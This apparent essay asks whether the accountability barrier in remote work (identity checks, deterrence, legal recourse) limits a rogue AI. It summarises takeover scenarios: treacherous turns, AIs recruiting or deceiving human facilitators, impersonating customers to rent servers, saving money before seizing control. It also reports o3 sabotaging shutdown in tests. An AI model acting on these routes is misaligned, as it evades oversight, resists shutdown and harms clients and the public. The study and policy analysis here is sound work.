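# Does the need for accountability in remote work constrain a rogue AI, or only sanctioned deployments?

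## What accountability does in remote work, and what counts as a rogue AI

Remote work is paid work that someone does for a client over a network, often without the two ever meeting. AI agents, meaning software that plans and carries out long tasks with little supervision, can do a growing share of it. But clients are reluctant to give work to a party they cannot identify, punish or make pay for harm, and an AI agent on its own is such a party. This reluctance is the accountability barrier, and a business that wants to sell an AI's labour has to overcome it. People disagree about whether the barrier also constrains a rogue AI, meaning a system that pursues aims nobody intended and that no person or organisation controls. The answer affects how dangerous such a system could become, because paid work brings money and often access to other people's computers.

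A software company might hire a contractor in another country to maintain the code behind its payment system, without anyone at the company ever meeting her. Within a week she can read and change software that moves customers' money. The company is comfortable with this because it has matched her passport to her face on a video call, spoken to two earlier clients, and had her sign a contract that a court where she lives will enforce. She also owns a flat there. The company pays her monthly in arrears, so dismissal would stop her pay as well as her access. She could still copy the customer database on her third day. The company is betting that she isn't the kind of person who would, that she has too much to lose, and that it can recover some of its money if it has misjudged her.

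Holding a remote worker accountable depends on her having a legal identity, which is easy to overlook because nearly everyone has one. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, describe identity as a legal construct that emerged with trade and cities, once people had to deal with others outside the circle they knew. In ancient Athens, a man needed registered citizenship to own land or ask a court to enforce a contract. A modern firm must register with a state before it can sue or be sued in that state's courts, and Hadfield and Koh treat being able to sue and be sued as necessary for either side to be willing to sign a contract. Credit rating agencies also need a stable name under which to keep a record. A client who hires remotely depends more on these institutions than an employer who sees the worker every day, because the client has less else to rely on.

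### Screening, deterrence and recourse

The company's three bets match three jobs that accountability does, and they come apart once the worker is unusual.

Screening happens before the work starts. The passport check and the calls to earlier clients filter out people the company would rather not hire, and their success doesn't depend on how much the applicant cares about her future. A con artist who plans to disappear on Friday has to pass the same checks as someone who hopes to stay ten years. A long work history is some indirect evidence that an applicant thinks ahead, because short-term thinkers rarely build one. But the hiring decision depends on whether the evidence is good and belongs to the person presenting it.

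Deterrence operates during the work, and it depends on the future entirely. Say a betrayal would gain the contractor an amount $G$. With probability $p$ the company discovers it and traces it to her. She then loses $F$, the value to her of future work with this client and with any others who hear of it, and $L$, the cost to her of damages, fines or prison. If self-interest is all that restrains her, she stays honest when

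$$G < p(F + L).$$

Someone who wants no further work has an $F$ near zero. If no court can reach her either, $L$ is near zero too, and almost any gain is enough. Payment in arrears helps a little, because she also stands to lose the unpaid month's wages.

Recourse comes after the harm and doesn't depend on the worker's state of mind. The company can recover at most its loss or the value of the assets a court can reach, whichever is smaller. If the stolen data costs the company $2 million and the worker's only reachable asset is a $200,000 flat, it can recover at most $200,000, before legal fees. Insurance or a deposit can raise that limit. If there is no defendant, the limit is zero, however good the contract is.

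Ordinary commerce relies on deterrence far more than hiring practices suggest, because monitoring workers is expensive. Kolt (2025), in the law review article *Governing AI Agents*, explains that clients often hire people for skills they lack themselves, which makes it hard for them to judge the work, and that nobody can evaluate some decisions at the time they are made. Monitoring also only identifies a problem, and someone still has to impose a consequence. Kolt cites an old comparison by the legal scholars Frank Easterbrook and Daniel Fischel, in which the law punishes bank robbers so that banks need not search everyone who walks in. If punishment does not affect a worker, the client has to learn everything that matters before granting access, or grant so little access that the worker would gain little from betrayal.

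### Why an AI has no accountability of its own

Now put an AI agent, by itself, in the contractor's place.

An AI system has no legal personality, so a company cannot sue it. The law firm Pinsent Masons, describing a UK Jurisdiction Taskforce statement on English law, writes that nobody can hold an AI system itself legally responsible for physical or economic harm, although people and businesses can in many contexts be liable for harm linked to its use. The Law Commission, which reviews the law of England and Wales, has floated legal personality for AI as a “perhaps radical” future option. Legal Futures' *Law Commission raises “radical” option of granting AI legal personality* reports that the Commission did not think it clear that any current system was advanced enough to warrant this.

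It has no assets either, or at least none that help a client. An AI can control money without owning it. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) points out that no technical obstacle stops someone from setting up an AI to trade shares through bank accounts it controls. An AI might then have plenty to spend, but a client who wants compensation has to name a defendant before a court will order payment, and the AI cannot be that defendant. Legal personality alone would not solve this. Wiggin, another law firm, quotes the Law Commission on “the complexity of granting AI the ability to hold funds and assets” in a way that makes accountability meaningful.

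The lack of a persistent identity is probably the deepest of these gaps, because legislation alone cannot close it. Hadfield and Koh observe that identity and registration systems for AI agents do not yet exist, and that agents might be able to erase or falsify any records kept on them. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* attributes the difficulty to missing "identity friction". A person cannot easily change her fingerprints or replace everyone who knows her, so a bad reputation follows her. An AI can potentially copy itself and take new credentials, much as a dishonest director winds up one company and opens another to escape the first one's debts.

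Copying also undermines dismissal, the simplest sanction. A dismissed contractor is gone, but when the company dismisses one copy of an AI, an identical copy can apply the next morning under another name, and it isn't obvious that anyone has lost anything. *How to Count AIs* (2026) distinguishes thin identity, which ties an AI's acts to a human who can answer for them, from thick identity. Thick identity would single out the AI agent itself, as an entity with stable and coherent goals, so that incentives could act on it directly. Thin identity is enough for a client who only needs somebody to sue, but it doesn't help when there is no human behind the AI.

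Kolt doubts that threats would work on an AI even if someone could direct them properly. AI systems do not by default value money or personal freedom, so fines and prison have no obvious effect on them, and neither does disgrace. He also thinks deterrence addresses the wrong fault, because an AI customer service agent that misstates company policy lacks competence, which a penalty does not fix.

Both points are fair for the systems Kolt mainly has in view. They apply less well to a misaligned AI, one that pursues aims its developer and operator did not intend, because there the fault is again one of motivation. An AI with long-range aims might also value money as a means to them, in which case losing a source of income would hinder it. Kolt notes research on power-seeking in AI systems as a possible exception to his own claim. So $F$ need not be zero for a misaligned AI. It depends on the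 system's aims and whether steady work serves them, which cannot be inferred from the fact that it is an AI. This reasoning does not extend to $L$, because a lawsuit cannot take property from something that legally owns none.

### What the operator supplies

Businesses do nonetheless use AI agents for serious work. They manage this by having an operator, a person or organisation that runs the AI and takes responsibility for what it does. An AI running with its operator's knowledge and permission is in a sanctioned deployment.

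Suppose an AI company offers an agent to maintain the same payment code. The client can vet the operator instead of the agent by looking it up in a company register, reading its accounts and calling its other customers. The operator signs the contract, takes out the insurance and pays for any damage the agent causes. Accountability can then do all three of its jobs through the operator. Deterrence works even if the agent fears nothing, because the operator stands to lose customers and money and so has reason to test the agent, limit its permissions, keep logs and switch it off when it misbehaves.

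*A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* describes an arrangement of this kind in Roman law, the *peculium*, a separate fund that a slave owner could grant so that the slave could do business on the owner's behalf. The owner was liable only up to the value of the fund, and people who dealt with the slave could make claims against it. The paper suggests a digital equivalent, with registered capital or insurance backing each AI agent.

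An operator may not be liable for everything its agent does. Hadfield and Koh note that few legal systems make anyone liable for actions they could not foresee or could not prevent, and that a principal ordinarily answers only for what falls within the agent's actual or apparent authority. Both limits are hard to apply when the instruction is as loose as "go make $1 million", an example they take from the AI entrepreneur Mustafa Suleyman. An operator might argue that it never foresaw what its agent did. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* warns that businesses may hesitate to deal with AI agents at all if owners keep the profits and outsiders carry the risk. This gives a client reason to write a tighter contract, with named duties, caps and an insurer, which is possible because there is an operator to contract with.

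Operators can also get worse at taking responsibility for their AI agents. *Adding AI ’employees’ is backfiring by creating new office scapegoats* (Rogelberg, 2026), an article in *Fortune*, covers research from Boston Consulting Group (BCG) on companies that give AI agents names and places on the organisation chart. Matthew Kropp, who led the BCG team, told the magazine that AI cannot be hired or fired and that “some human person has to be responsible for that process”. His team studied whether people behave as though they believe this.

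*Putting AI on the Org Chart* (Wiles, Hsu and colleagues, 2026), the draft paper behind the coverage, surveyed 1,261 managers in human resources and finance. 31% said their leadership presents AI as an employee or teammate, and 23% said AI agents appear on their company's organisation or workflow charts. The researchers then gave managers five documents with planted errors to review and sign off. Human resources managers reviewed job descriptions, and finance managers reviewed budget documents. Within each field, the documents differed only in their stated author, which was an AI tool, an AI employee or a human employee.

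Across the whole sample, the label had no statistically significant effect on any main outcome. The effects appeared among managers whose companies already had AI agents on their charts. In that group, compared with the “AI tool” label, the “AI employee” label reduced the share of errors caught by 7 percentage points (a relative drop of about 16%) and raised requests for further review by 22 points. Managers also assigned about 9 points less of the responsibility to themselves and 8 points more to the AI. Wiles and colleagues use the term “accountability wedge” for this result, in which people feel that responsibility has moved to the AI even though only humans can be held to account.

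Popular accounts of the finding overstate the evidence. Neither Rogelberg nor BCG's *Why You Shouldn’t Treat AI Agents Like Employees* (2026), which reports an 18% drop in errors caught, mentions that the effect appeared only in a subgroup. Krass, in *Adding AI to the Org Chart?*, an article for an MIT research initiative, counts 813 reliable responses. If the 23% share held among them, the subgroup had only roughly 190, divided among three labels. Companies also chose whether to put AI on the chart, so something else about those companies may explain why their managers reacted. The study is a weak measure of how much oversight slips, but it is decent evidence that oversight *can* slip while legal responsibility stays the same, leaving an operator who can still be held liable but is less likely to catch the AI's errors.

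### Three cases

An AI seeking work can be in at least three different situations, and the need for accountability affects it differently in each. Arguments about AI and accountability often go wrong by treating these situations as the same.

In the ordinary commercial case, an AI works as its operator intends. The need for accountability is a real barrier here, but the operator can overcome it by putting its name and money behind the system. It is uncertain whether an operator will do this for a given system and job, and at what price. If operators refuse or insurers charge too much, humans keep the work even if the AI could do it well. These decisions affect how fast businesses adopt AI, and they don't depend on the AI's own aims.

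Accountability is a weaker constraint when the AI is misaligned but still inside a sanctioned deployment. The contract, insurer and register entry are the same as they would be for an aligned AI. The client screened the operator, but that told it very little about what the agent is trying to do, and the operator may not know either. If the agent plants a flaw in the payment code, the client can still sue, but screening can no longer keep the agent out because it already has access. *How to Count AIs* compares this kind of legal order to one in which only Walmart is liable when a Walmart employee goes on a murderous rampage. It is unclear whether liability makes the operator vigilant enough to catch the agent before it does damage that money cannot repair or uses the operator's good standing for its own ends.

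A rogue AI has no operator. It might be a copy that has left its developer's servers, or an agent that has escaped the control of the business that ran it. A criminal who uses an AI agent to commit fraud is that agent's operator, even if well hidden, so the agent is doing what its operator intends and is not rogue. An AI can also lose its operator without being misaligned. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* gives the example of an agent that keeps running after its owner dies, and argues that it would be wrong to assume that ownerless systems will produce only crime and spam. It expects such cases to become common but offers no figures. A harmless ownerless agent would meet the same obstacles as a rogue AI when looking for paid work, since clients see only that nobody is accountable for it.

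A rogue AI lacks the arrangement that makes commercial deployment possible. It has no company to sign contracts, no insurer, and no assets from which a client could recover damages. Whether this stops it depends on whether it can find clients who don't ask for accountability, fake it for those who do, or get a human to take responsibility for its work. It also depends on how long any of these methods lasts once clients start to check.

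## The case that the barrier stops only sanctioned deployments

A rogue AI has nobody to answer for it, but on one view that hardly matters. The accountability barrier slows honest businesses that want to sell AI labour, while a system that is willing to lie gets past it. The argument runs like this:

1. Accountability restrains a worker by threatening a future loss, such as cancelled contracts, damages or prison.
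2. A rogue AI that plans one decisive act has little future business to lose.
3. Where a client insists on an accountable party, the AI can pose as one or work through one.
4. So the costs of accountability fall on those who comply.

Conclusion: the barrier limits sanctioned deployments and does little to limit a rogue AI.

A decisive act here means one that leaves nobody able to punish the AI afterwards, such as disabling everyone who could shut it down. Copying a client's customer database wouldn't count, because the client and the police could still punish the AI.

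These premises come from writing that is mostly about whether AI could overpower humanity and mentions hiring only in passing. Some of its claims are convincing about a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, but much less so about an AI trying to win a contract.

### Good behaviour from a weak AI

*Superintelligence* (2014), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, is the best-known source of the idea that an AI might behave well only while it has to. Bostrom imagines researchers testing an AI in a sandbox, a closed environment where it can do little damage. It cooperates better as it gets smarter, so they conclude that smarter systems are safer and let it out. Once it is strong enough, it turns on them without warning and pursues its own aims. Bostrom calls this the treacherous turn. The researchers had seen how the AI acted when people could stop it, and they mistook this for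 evidence of what it wanted.

A client who reads a contractor's reviews makes a similar inference, but a reliable contractor and a patient cheat would both have two years of good reviews.

Bostrom also suggests that an AI might not mind being shut down, because it expects its programmers to build a successor with similar goals. It might even malfunction in a way that reassures them, so that they trust the successor more. Dismissal would not deprive such an AI of anything it values.

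The misaligned AI in Bostrom's story is still under its developers' control while it earns their trust, so it is part of a sanctioned deployment, and its developers can vouch for it to everyone else. A rogue AI would have to win the trust of strangers with no company behind it, which is harder.

*The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) raises the same worry about proposals to train AI agents to obey the law, since an agent might obey only while it believes that someone is watching. The paper cites experiments by the AI company Anthropic in which models acknowledged a rule in their written reasoning and then deliberately broke it. These experiments are evidence that a model can knowingly break a rule, but they are weaker evidence for the treacherous turn, which also requires a model to behave well for a long time in order to exploit the trust it gains.

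Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares state the view more directly in *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that humans often keep promises even when cheating would benefit them because a good reputation is valuable among people who deal with each other repeatedly. Evolution could not easily limit honesty to occasions when reputation was at stake, so it produced a general distaste for cheating. They see no reason to expect training to give an AI the same distaste. Without it, an AI's only reason to keep a promise would be self-interest, and a superintelligence would know that nobody could punish it for breaking its word.

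In the deal Yudkowsky and Soares have in mind, humans let an AI grow into a superintelligence, and in return it spends a significant share of the universe's resources on a future that humans would like. The legal scholar Peter Salib argues in an interview, *Peter Salib on AI Rights for Human Safety* (Filan, 2025), that a contract in which an AI promises not to destroy humanity is useless, because a breach would leave no judges to enforce it. An ordinary contract to maintain software is different, since the courts and the other clients are still there after a breach. Yudkowsky and Soares themselves allow that weaker AIs may keep deals.

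### Money, allies and property

Holden Karnofsky gives a detailed account of how an AI might work through accountable people in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a 2022 essay on his blog Cold Takes. He assumes the AI can do anything a human could do while working remotely from a computer, but not that it is much smarter than people. He asks only whether AIs could disempower humanity, and sets aside why they would want to.

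In Karnofsky's main scenario, companies create enormous numbers of these AIs because they are profitable. The AIs mostly behave themselves while they wait for a good opportunity. They run on servers in a few places, which humans could attack or switch off, so they need what he calls an "AI headquarters", a property where they can run servers and factories without interference.

The AIs could get a headquarters through human allies, whom they might recruit with lies, threats, or a sincere promise of better treatment once the AIs are in charge. They could give the allies valuable inventions and instructions for making money, and ask them to rent servers and buy land. The authorities would find it hard to notice anything wrong because the headquarters would officially be human property. Alternatively, the AIs could exploit security holes in a company's servers and appear to be doing the company's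 work. Karnofsky also suggests in a footnote that an AI could rent computing power by impersonating a customer, since cloud providers don't usually require anyone to turn up in person.

When a rogue AI works through allies, every formal accountability requirement is met. A landlord who lets a warehouse to one of these allies has a real tenant with a credit history and can sue that tenant for unpaid rent, but this does not restrain the AI using the warehouse.

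Karnofsky's argument also depends on how many copies could run at once. He assumes that training the first such AI takes $10^{30}$ computing operations and that running one copy takes $10^{14}$ operations per second. The computation used for training could therefore run one copy for $10^{16}$ seconds, or about 300 million years. This means the developer could use its training hardware to run several hundred million copies for about a year each, equivalent to roughly 5–10% of the world's working-age population. A group that large could earn money, recruit allies and develop weapons at the same time, and could keep going after many failures.

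*Analysing a 2036 takeover scenario*, a reply to Karnofsky on the Effective Altruism Forum, casts doubt on whether anyone could put so many AIs to work quickly. A manager who suddenly received a thousand new knowledge workers would have to write job descriptions and set up a hierarchy before they were much use, and new physical products need trials and regulatory approval. The reply also puts the cost of the training run at about $10 trillion in 2021 prices, around a tenth of world output. It still describes Karnofsky's conclusion as plausible and not critically dependent on the exact numbers.

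That seems reasonable for a takeover that begins inside a large AI company. The numbers matter much more for a rogue AI. Companies chose to run Karnofsky's hundreds of millions of copies, so the copies begin in sanctioned deployments and benefit from their operators' good standing. They don't have to find clients or pay for servers before they can act.

Karnofsky's appendix also covers a world in which humans create few AIs, which is closer to the situation of a rogue AI looking for work. A single AI hacks into enough servers to make a few copies of itself and recruits a few human allies. It then earns money and acquires computing power until the allies are running a huge number of AIs. To an outsider, this might look like a group of people renting servers for a trading business. In this case, the AI meets the accountability barrier at the start, when it has the fewest copies and the least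 money. Karnofsky describes the appendix as speculative and offers these cases as illustrations.

### Deterrence and screening

Premise 1 describes deterrence well, and deterrence can in principle work on a misaligned AI. In *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, Thompson (2025) models an AI that wants zinc for making paperclips and gives no weight to human welfare. It can buy the zinc or steal it. Stealing is better for the AI if humans let it go, but worse than buying if they take the zinc back and impose a penalty. Humans will do this only when enforcement costs less than the harm from the theft. In that case, the AI expects the penalty and pays the market price. Thompson argues that an AI with any goal has reason to pursue it by the cheapest means, so penalties can deter it even if it doesn't care about money or disgrace for their own sake.

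*How to Count AIs* reaches a similar conclusion, provided the penalty falls on the right AI. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) is more sceptical, arguing that punishment after the event has no demonstrated effect on an AI agent's next act. That caution is fair because Thompson's paper presents a model and does not test any AI system. But even if Thompson is right, a penalty cannot deter a rogue AI until someone can find it and take away something it uses.

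Premise 1 says nothing about screening, which works however little an applicant fears the future. This is a serious gap in the argument.

In an argument about screening, Yudkowsky and Soares compare an AI offering a deal to a used-car salesman. A working car is worth $10,000 to the buyer, a broken one is worth nothing, and the price is $8,000, so the buyer should pay only if the car has more than an 80% chance of working. But salesmen who are smarter than their customers can be honest with a mechanic and sell broken cars to everyone else. They think humans are the gullible customers, because humans cannot look inside an AI and work out what it would do once it was much more powerful.

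This is a strong objection to trusting an AI because of what it says about its intentions. Hiring works differently. Clients can't read a human applicant's mind either, so they check documents, former clients and bank details. A rogue AI has no genuine ones, and keeping its intentions secret doesn't help it pass these checks. It has to fake the evidence or use someone else's, so the argument depends on premise 3 much more than the order of the premises suggests.

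### Whether a rogue AI has business to lose

Premise 2 is plausible for an AI on the day of its decisive act, but much less so for the months before, when it still has to pay for the computers it runs on.

Suppose a rogue AI earns $5,000 a month from a contract, spends $3,000 of that on servers, and expects the contract to last another year. Losing the contract would cost it the $24,000 it would otherwise save. If there is a 90% chance that the client would trace a theft to it and dismiss it, stealing is worthwhile only for a gain above $21,600. This is true whatever the AI's goals are, and even though no court can punish it. If losing the contract also meant losing its servers, the AI would have to be even more careful.

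The idea of a treacherous turn implies this restraint. *Treacherous Turn*, an entry on the Alignment Forum, explains that an agent may prefer to cooperate and trade until it is capable enough to get more by other means. Until then, a good reputation is useful to the AI, so a client who hires it might get good work for a long time, although the AI could be saving the money for something terrible.

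Salib gives some reasons to think a rogue AI's future business would nonetheless be worth little. Under current law an AI is somebody's property. If people catch one trying to escape, the legal system will support turning it off, so both sides have reason to strike first and as hard as they can. Any money the AI earns is also insecure, because it has no legal claim against anyone who takes the coins from its digital wallet. Guive likewise says in *The case for AI property rights* that an AI without legal standing has “nothing to lose but its chains”. *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib's article with Simon Goldstein, proposes giving AIs rights to make contracts, hold property and sue. Humans and AIs could then trade repeatedly, and each would have more to gain from the next trade than from a fight.

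Salib and Goldstein's analysis applies to AIs that are strong enough to be a threat but not so strong that they have nothing to fear from humans. For these AIs, their argument gives good reason to expect less from reputation than with a human contractor. Salib told Filan that reputation without courts has mostly supported small trades in close communities. But an AI still needs the income it lives on, even if that income is insecure.

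A different objection is that an AI might care about its reputation only among other AIs. In *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, Yudkowsky and Soares point out that nobody regards a farmer as a thief for taking eggs from his hens, and they expect AIs to see theft from humans the same way. That could well be true in an economy that AIs run, but an AI that depends on human clients has to care what those clients think.

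It would be natural to expect a patient AI to behave better, since it puts more weight on future business. Two models give opposite answers. Thompson considers an AI that is too strong to punish and deals with humans indefinitely. It can take everything now, gaining $S$ at first and only $s$ in each later period, because humans stop producing much. Or it can take a smaller amount $T$ every period and leave people a reason to keep working. If $\delta$ is the weight it gives to the next period compared with the present one, it takes the smaller amount when

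$$\delta(S-s) \geq S-T.$$

With $S=100$, $T=20$ and $s=5$, the AI holds back if $\delta$ is at least about 0.84. Thompson expects AIs to be patient because a digital system can be backed up and has no natural lifespan. An AI that holds back is still dishonest, since it takes things without paying for them.

Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, finds that patience makes an AI more dangerous. His AI earns a reward $r$ in each period, and humans may shut it down in any period with probability $h$. It can instead pay a one-off cost $C$ to seize control and remove that risk for good. With $\gamma$ as the weight on the next period, the two choices are worth

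$$V_{\text{stay}}=\frac{r}{1-\gamma(1-h)}, \qquad V_{\text{seize}}=-C+\frac{\gamma r}{1-\gamma}.$$

If $\gamma$ is 0.99 and $h$ is 1%, staying is worth about $50r$ and seizing control is worth $99r-C$. The AI therefore gains from seizing control unless $C$ exceeds about 49 periods of reward.

The two models give different results because they describe different kinds of betrayal. Thompson's AI reduces its later income when it steals, while Saklakov's AI secures its later income through betrayal. A rogue AI that copies a client's database is like Thompson's, because it gains once and may lose the contract. Premise 2 requires the kind of betrayal in Saklakov's model, which makes later income safe.

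Saklakov also assumes that an attempt to seize control always succeeds. If failure meant permanent shutdown, an attempt would be worthwhile on the same numbers only if its chance of success was above about 51%, even if it had no other downside. An AI with worse odds might do better to wait until they improved, and it would need to keep its clients in the meantime.

### Posing as someone else or working through them

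Premise 3 is an empirical claim, which Yudkowsky and Soares support in another part of their supplement, *How will AIs be able to affect us if they're digital?*. They say that an AI with internet access can do anything a remote worker or hacker could do from a computer, and that it can get people to help by paying, tricking or blackmailing them, or simply by asking. Their examples include crime bosses who ran their empires from prison, and users who demanded the return of GPT-4o when OpenAI withdrew it, although the model had not been trying to win supporters. AI agents can also hire people through a website called RentAHuman and pay them in cryptocurrency, though The Decoder describes the site as probably a joke in *A new platform lets AI agents pay humans*.

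These examples make it plausible that an AI could get some help from some people, but passing as an accountable worker takes more. For the length of the contract, a facilitator has to lend his name, and perhaps his face, to work he doesn't control. The client accepts him because it can sue him, and that risk gives him a reason to ask what he is putting his name to. An AI could deceive him, or choose someone desperate enough not to ask. How often that works has to be judged from the evidence on false identities.

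The AI would also have trouble holding the facilitator accountable. The wages go into his bank account, and any property he buys is legally his. If he keeps the money or property for himself, the AI cannot take him to court. An imprisoned crime boss can still get his associates to cooperate because they know what he has paid people and what he has done to those who cheated him. A new rogue AI has no such record. It could use threats, or pay in small amounts and promise more later, but the promise works only if the facilitator expects the AI to keep it.

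Premises 2 and 3 are therefore harder to reconcile than they seem. An AI that works through people for months needs them to believe it will deal with them again, so it has something to lose by giving them reason to doubt that. Impersonation avoids this problem, but the AI then has to pass the client's checks alone.

### If only some of the premises hold

Even if premises 1 to 3 are true, premise 4 doesn't quite follow. A rogue AI avoids the registration, insurance and testing that honest operators pay for, but it has other costs, such as false documents and the facilitator's share of the wages. It may also have to take worse-paid work from clients who check less. The conclusion therefore needs the further premise that evading accountability costs little compared with what the work earns.

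Honest operators also don't bear all the losses a misaligned agent causes, because the law may not hold them liable for what they didn't foresee. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) concludes that nobody is responsible when an agent working for a user decides by itself to commit a crime, which leaves the victim to bear the loss.

Suppose a rogue AI has no future business to protect but cannot pass as an accountable party. Threats won't restrain it, but it can work only for clients who don't check whether it is accountable, so the barrier limits it through screening alone.

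If a rogue AI can pass as a human worker but still needs the income, it gets the job and does it well, perhaps for years. The barrier hasn't kept it out of paid work, although the prospect of another contract still discourages small betrayals. The main danger is then what it does with its earnings, and what it might do once it no longer needs them.

If a rogue AI can pass screening and has nothing to lose, neither screening nor deterrence protects the client, who can only leave little worth taking. Thompson describes a version of this in which an overwhelmingly strong AI gets only one chance to take anything from humans. The AI steals any surplus people produce. But if they produce only enough to live on, a sufficiently patient AI does better to pay them in advance for more, because it cannot steal goods that don't exist yet. A client is in a similar position when it decides how much access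 to give a new contractor in the first week.

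## The case that the barrier also limits a rogue AI

The argument that accountability limits a rogue AI is that the AI has to pay for its servers every month, even if it may need to betray a client only once. To earn that money, it needs clients and accounts they can pay into, and each new client or account provider may ask who it is. A human fraudster faces the same questions but can live cheaply between jobs, whereas an AI can't run without computing power.

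A rogue AI becomes harder to hide as it grows. One copy working for one client under a false name leaves few records, but a hundred copies need many names, accounts and server contracts. An investigator who finds one of these might follow a shared payment address or device to the rest. If ordinary businesses refuse to deal with the AI, it can still deal with people who don't check identities, but they are likely to pay less for its work and charge more for what it buys.

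Even a modest penalty of this kind can greatly reduce an AI's savings. The AI in the earlier example earns $5,000 a month and spends $3,000 on servers, which leaves it $2,000. If working outside lawful markets cut its pay by a fifth and raised its server costs by a fifth, it would earn $4,000 and spend $3,600, so its savings would fall by 80%, to $400. Saving a month's server rent for a second copy would then take nine months instead of six weeks. But an AI that earned $50,000 a month on the same servers would lose less than a quarter of its savings. The effect of exclusion therefore depends on how far the AI's earnings exceed its running costs, and nobody knows this for a rogue AI.

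Few writers defend the whole of this argument. *How to Count AIs*, by Salib, Goldstein and the law professor Yonathan Arbel, makes the claim about resources and adds that an escaped AI would struggle to buy computing power. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* makes the claim about exclusion. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (Gong, 2026) describes the checks that a software agent would face in regulated finance, but it is about agents that work for somebody. None of the three papers discusses in depth the idea that an AI leaves more traces as it grows. All three also rely on institutions that mostly don't exist yet, so they better support the claim that the barrier *could* limit a rogue AI than the claim that it already does.

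### Why an AI needs resources

The central claim of *How to Count AIs* is the resource constraint thesis. An agent is something that acts in ways that promote a goal, and it needs resources to reach that goal, whatever it is. An AI that runs a vending machine needs stock. Legal permissions are resources too, because what an agent can do may depend on having a licence. Computing power matters most, since an AI with more of it can run more copies that reason for longer, and an AI with none fails at whatever it was doing. Anyone who can take these resources away therefore has leverage over the AI.

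From the same premise, AI safety researchers usually draw the more worrying conclusion that an agent that needs resources has a reason to grab them. Both conclusions are sound, and which one matters more depends on whether someone else controls what the AI needs. For example, a court can order a bank to freeze an account, but it can't seize stolen computing power that it doesn't know about.

The paper applies the thesis to an AI that copies its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) to a secret place online. It compares weights in a folder to DNA in a test tube, because the weights do nothing until someone runs them. The escaped copy would be "unbanked", and companies that sell computing power would have a reason to prefer customers they can sue.

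This reasoning is weaker for sellers of computing power than for employers. A software company that lets a stranger into its payment code could lose far more than it pays him. If a server company takes payment in advance and its customer robs a third party, the third party bears the loss. The server company has little reason to care whether it could sue the customer, unless the law makes it responsible or the customer endangers its machines or reputation.

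### Thin and thick identity

To take resources from an AI that has done harm, a court has to know which AI did it. This is why *How to Count AIs* calls for thick identity, which singles out the AI agent, as well as thin identity, which links the agent to a human.

Banks already establish something like thin identity through know-your-customer (KYC) checks, which tie payments to people the authorities can find. If a rogue AI were behind a payment, the checks would at best lead to a facilitator, and punishing that person may do the AI little harm.

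The paper uses the example of identical twins, Anna and Betty, to show why penalties depend on thick identity. Whenever either twin misbehaves, Anna gets the blame. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna won't restrain Betty. If instead both twins are content as long as one of them gets what she wants, Anna will confess to Betty's crimes and may give Betty all her property before a court can take it. The only way to deter them is to treat them as one agent and punish both.

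Copies of an AI could be like either pair of twins, and it is hard to tell which from outside. The paper cites Palisade Research's tests, in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged its shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 initial runs. Models that already resisted shutdown did so more often when their instructions said the machine held their only copy, although this effect was fairly small. The paper takes this as a sign that some models extend their self-interest to their copies. A response to a change in wording is weak evidence of a model's goals. But if the paper is right, shutting down one copy of a rogue AI would be a mild penalty while others kept running.

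### Companies that AIs run

The paper's solution is the algorithmic corporation, or A-corp, a company that humans own and AIs run. It could hold property and sign contracts, and a client could sue it. Its owners would have to identify themselves, which would solve the problem of thin identity, but they would normally risk only the money they invested.

Suppose an A-corp offers to maintain the software company's payment code. Its AI manager holds a private key, a secret code for signing the company's acts so that others can verify them. The manager can give other AIs narrower credentials, such as one for reading the code and another for spending up to $100. The client checks each signature against a public registry in a fraction of a second, much as a web browser checks that a site is genuine. If the registry shows that an AI can commit the A-corp to no more than $10,000, a larger order fails.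 If one of the AIs plants a flaw in the code, the A-corp cannot shift the blame to that AI, because the AIs within a company have no legal status of their own. The client sues, and a court takes the A-corp's assets, including the money it needs for computing power.

On the paper's account, thick identity should emerge from this arrangement without anyone looking inside a model. A manager that gives a full key to an AI with different goals could lose everything the company owns, with no way to recover it in court. The manager therefore has reason to share control only with AIs that have the same goals, and to give the others small, supervised jobs. A-corps whose managers get this wrong run out of money and close. The survivors should behave like single agents with stable goals, so that a fine on the company sets back the AIs that control it.

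This is a prediction about how AIs would organise themselves. The paper invites sceptics to try an online simulation in which language models respond to changing legal penalties, but that is far from a working A-corp. Human companies face similar competitive pressure, yet some survive for years with managers who steal from them.

A rogue AI would also have trouble using the proposal, because every A-corp needs an identifiable human owner. The AI would have to find a facilitator to nominally own the company. Limited liability might make this easier, because the facilitator would risk only his stake in the company and not his personal assets. The paper responds that courts can already hold owners personally liable when a company has too little capital or is a cover for fraud, and it urges courts to do so readily with A-corps. This would deter a facilitator who understood the risk and had something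 to lose.

### An AI that saves up for a treacherous turn

A patient AI might use an A-corp to accumulate money until it is strong enough to turn on people. *How to Count AIs* accepts that A-corps cannot solve this problem alone, but argues that they would help. If an AI earns money through a registered company, the authorities can watch it and confiscate the proceeds. Having a lawful way to pursue its goals would also leave the AI with less to gain from going rogue, as in Salib and Goldstein's case for AI rights. Other A-corps that profit from a stable legal order would have reason to defend that order against a rogue AI. People could also borrow the tools that A-corps develop for monitoring their own AIs.

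The point about a lawful alternative has some merit. In Saklakov's model, an AI with a 1% chance of shutdown in each period gains from seizing control unless the attempt would forfeit more than about 49 periods of reward. If legal protection reduced that chance to 0.1%, the threshold would fall to about 8 periods, so the AI would have much less reason to try.

But an A-corp offers the AI little protection of this kind. According to a footnote in the paper, an owner whose aims differ from the AI's would not naturally want company money spent on the AI's aims. The owner might take all the assets as dividends and close the company. If the company is doing well, the owner might prefer to let the AI use some of the money as a sort of salary. This arrangement is plausible while the AI earns more than a replacement would, but it gives the AI little security when a better model comes out.

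Most of this reply concerns an AI that still works within the law but might go rogue. An AI that is already rogue has no A-corp to lose, so the prospect of keeping one cannot restrain it, although other A-corps might still help to catch it. The threat of confiscation also cannot deter an AI on the day of a decisive act. But A-corps could make saving money beforehand slower and easier to notice, if AIs have trouble earning money without one.

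### What an AI loses when it loses its registration

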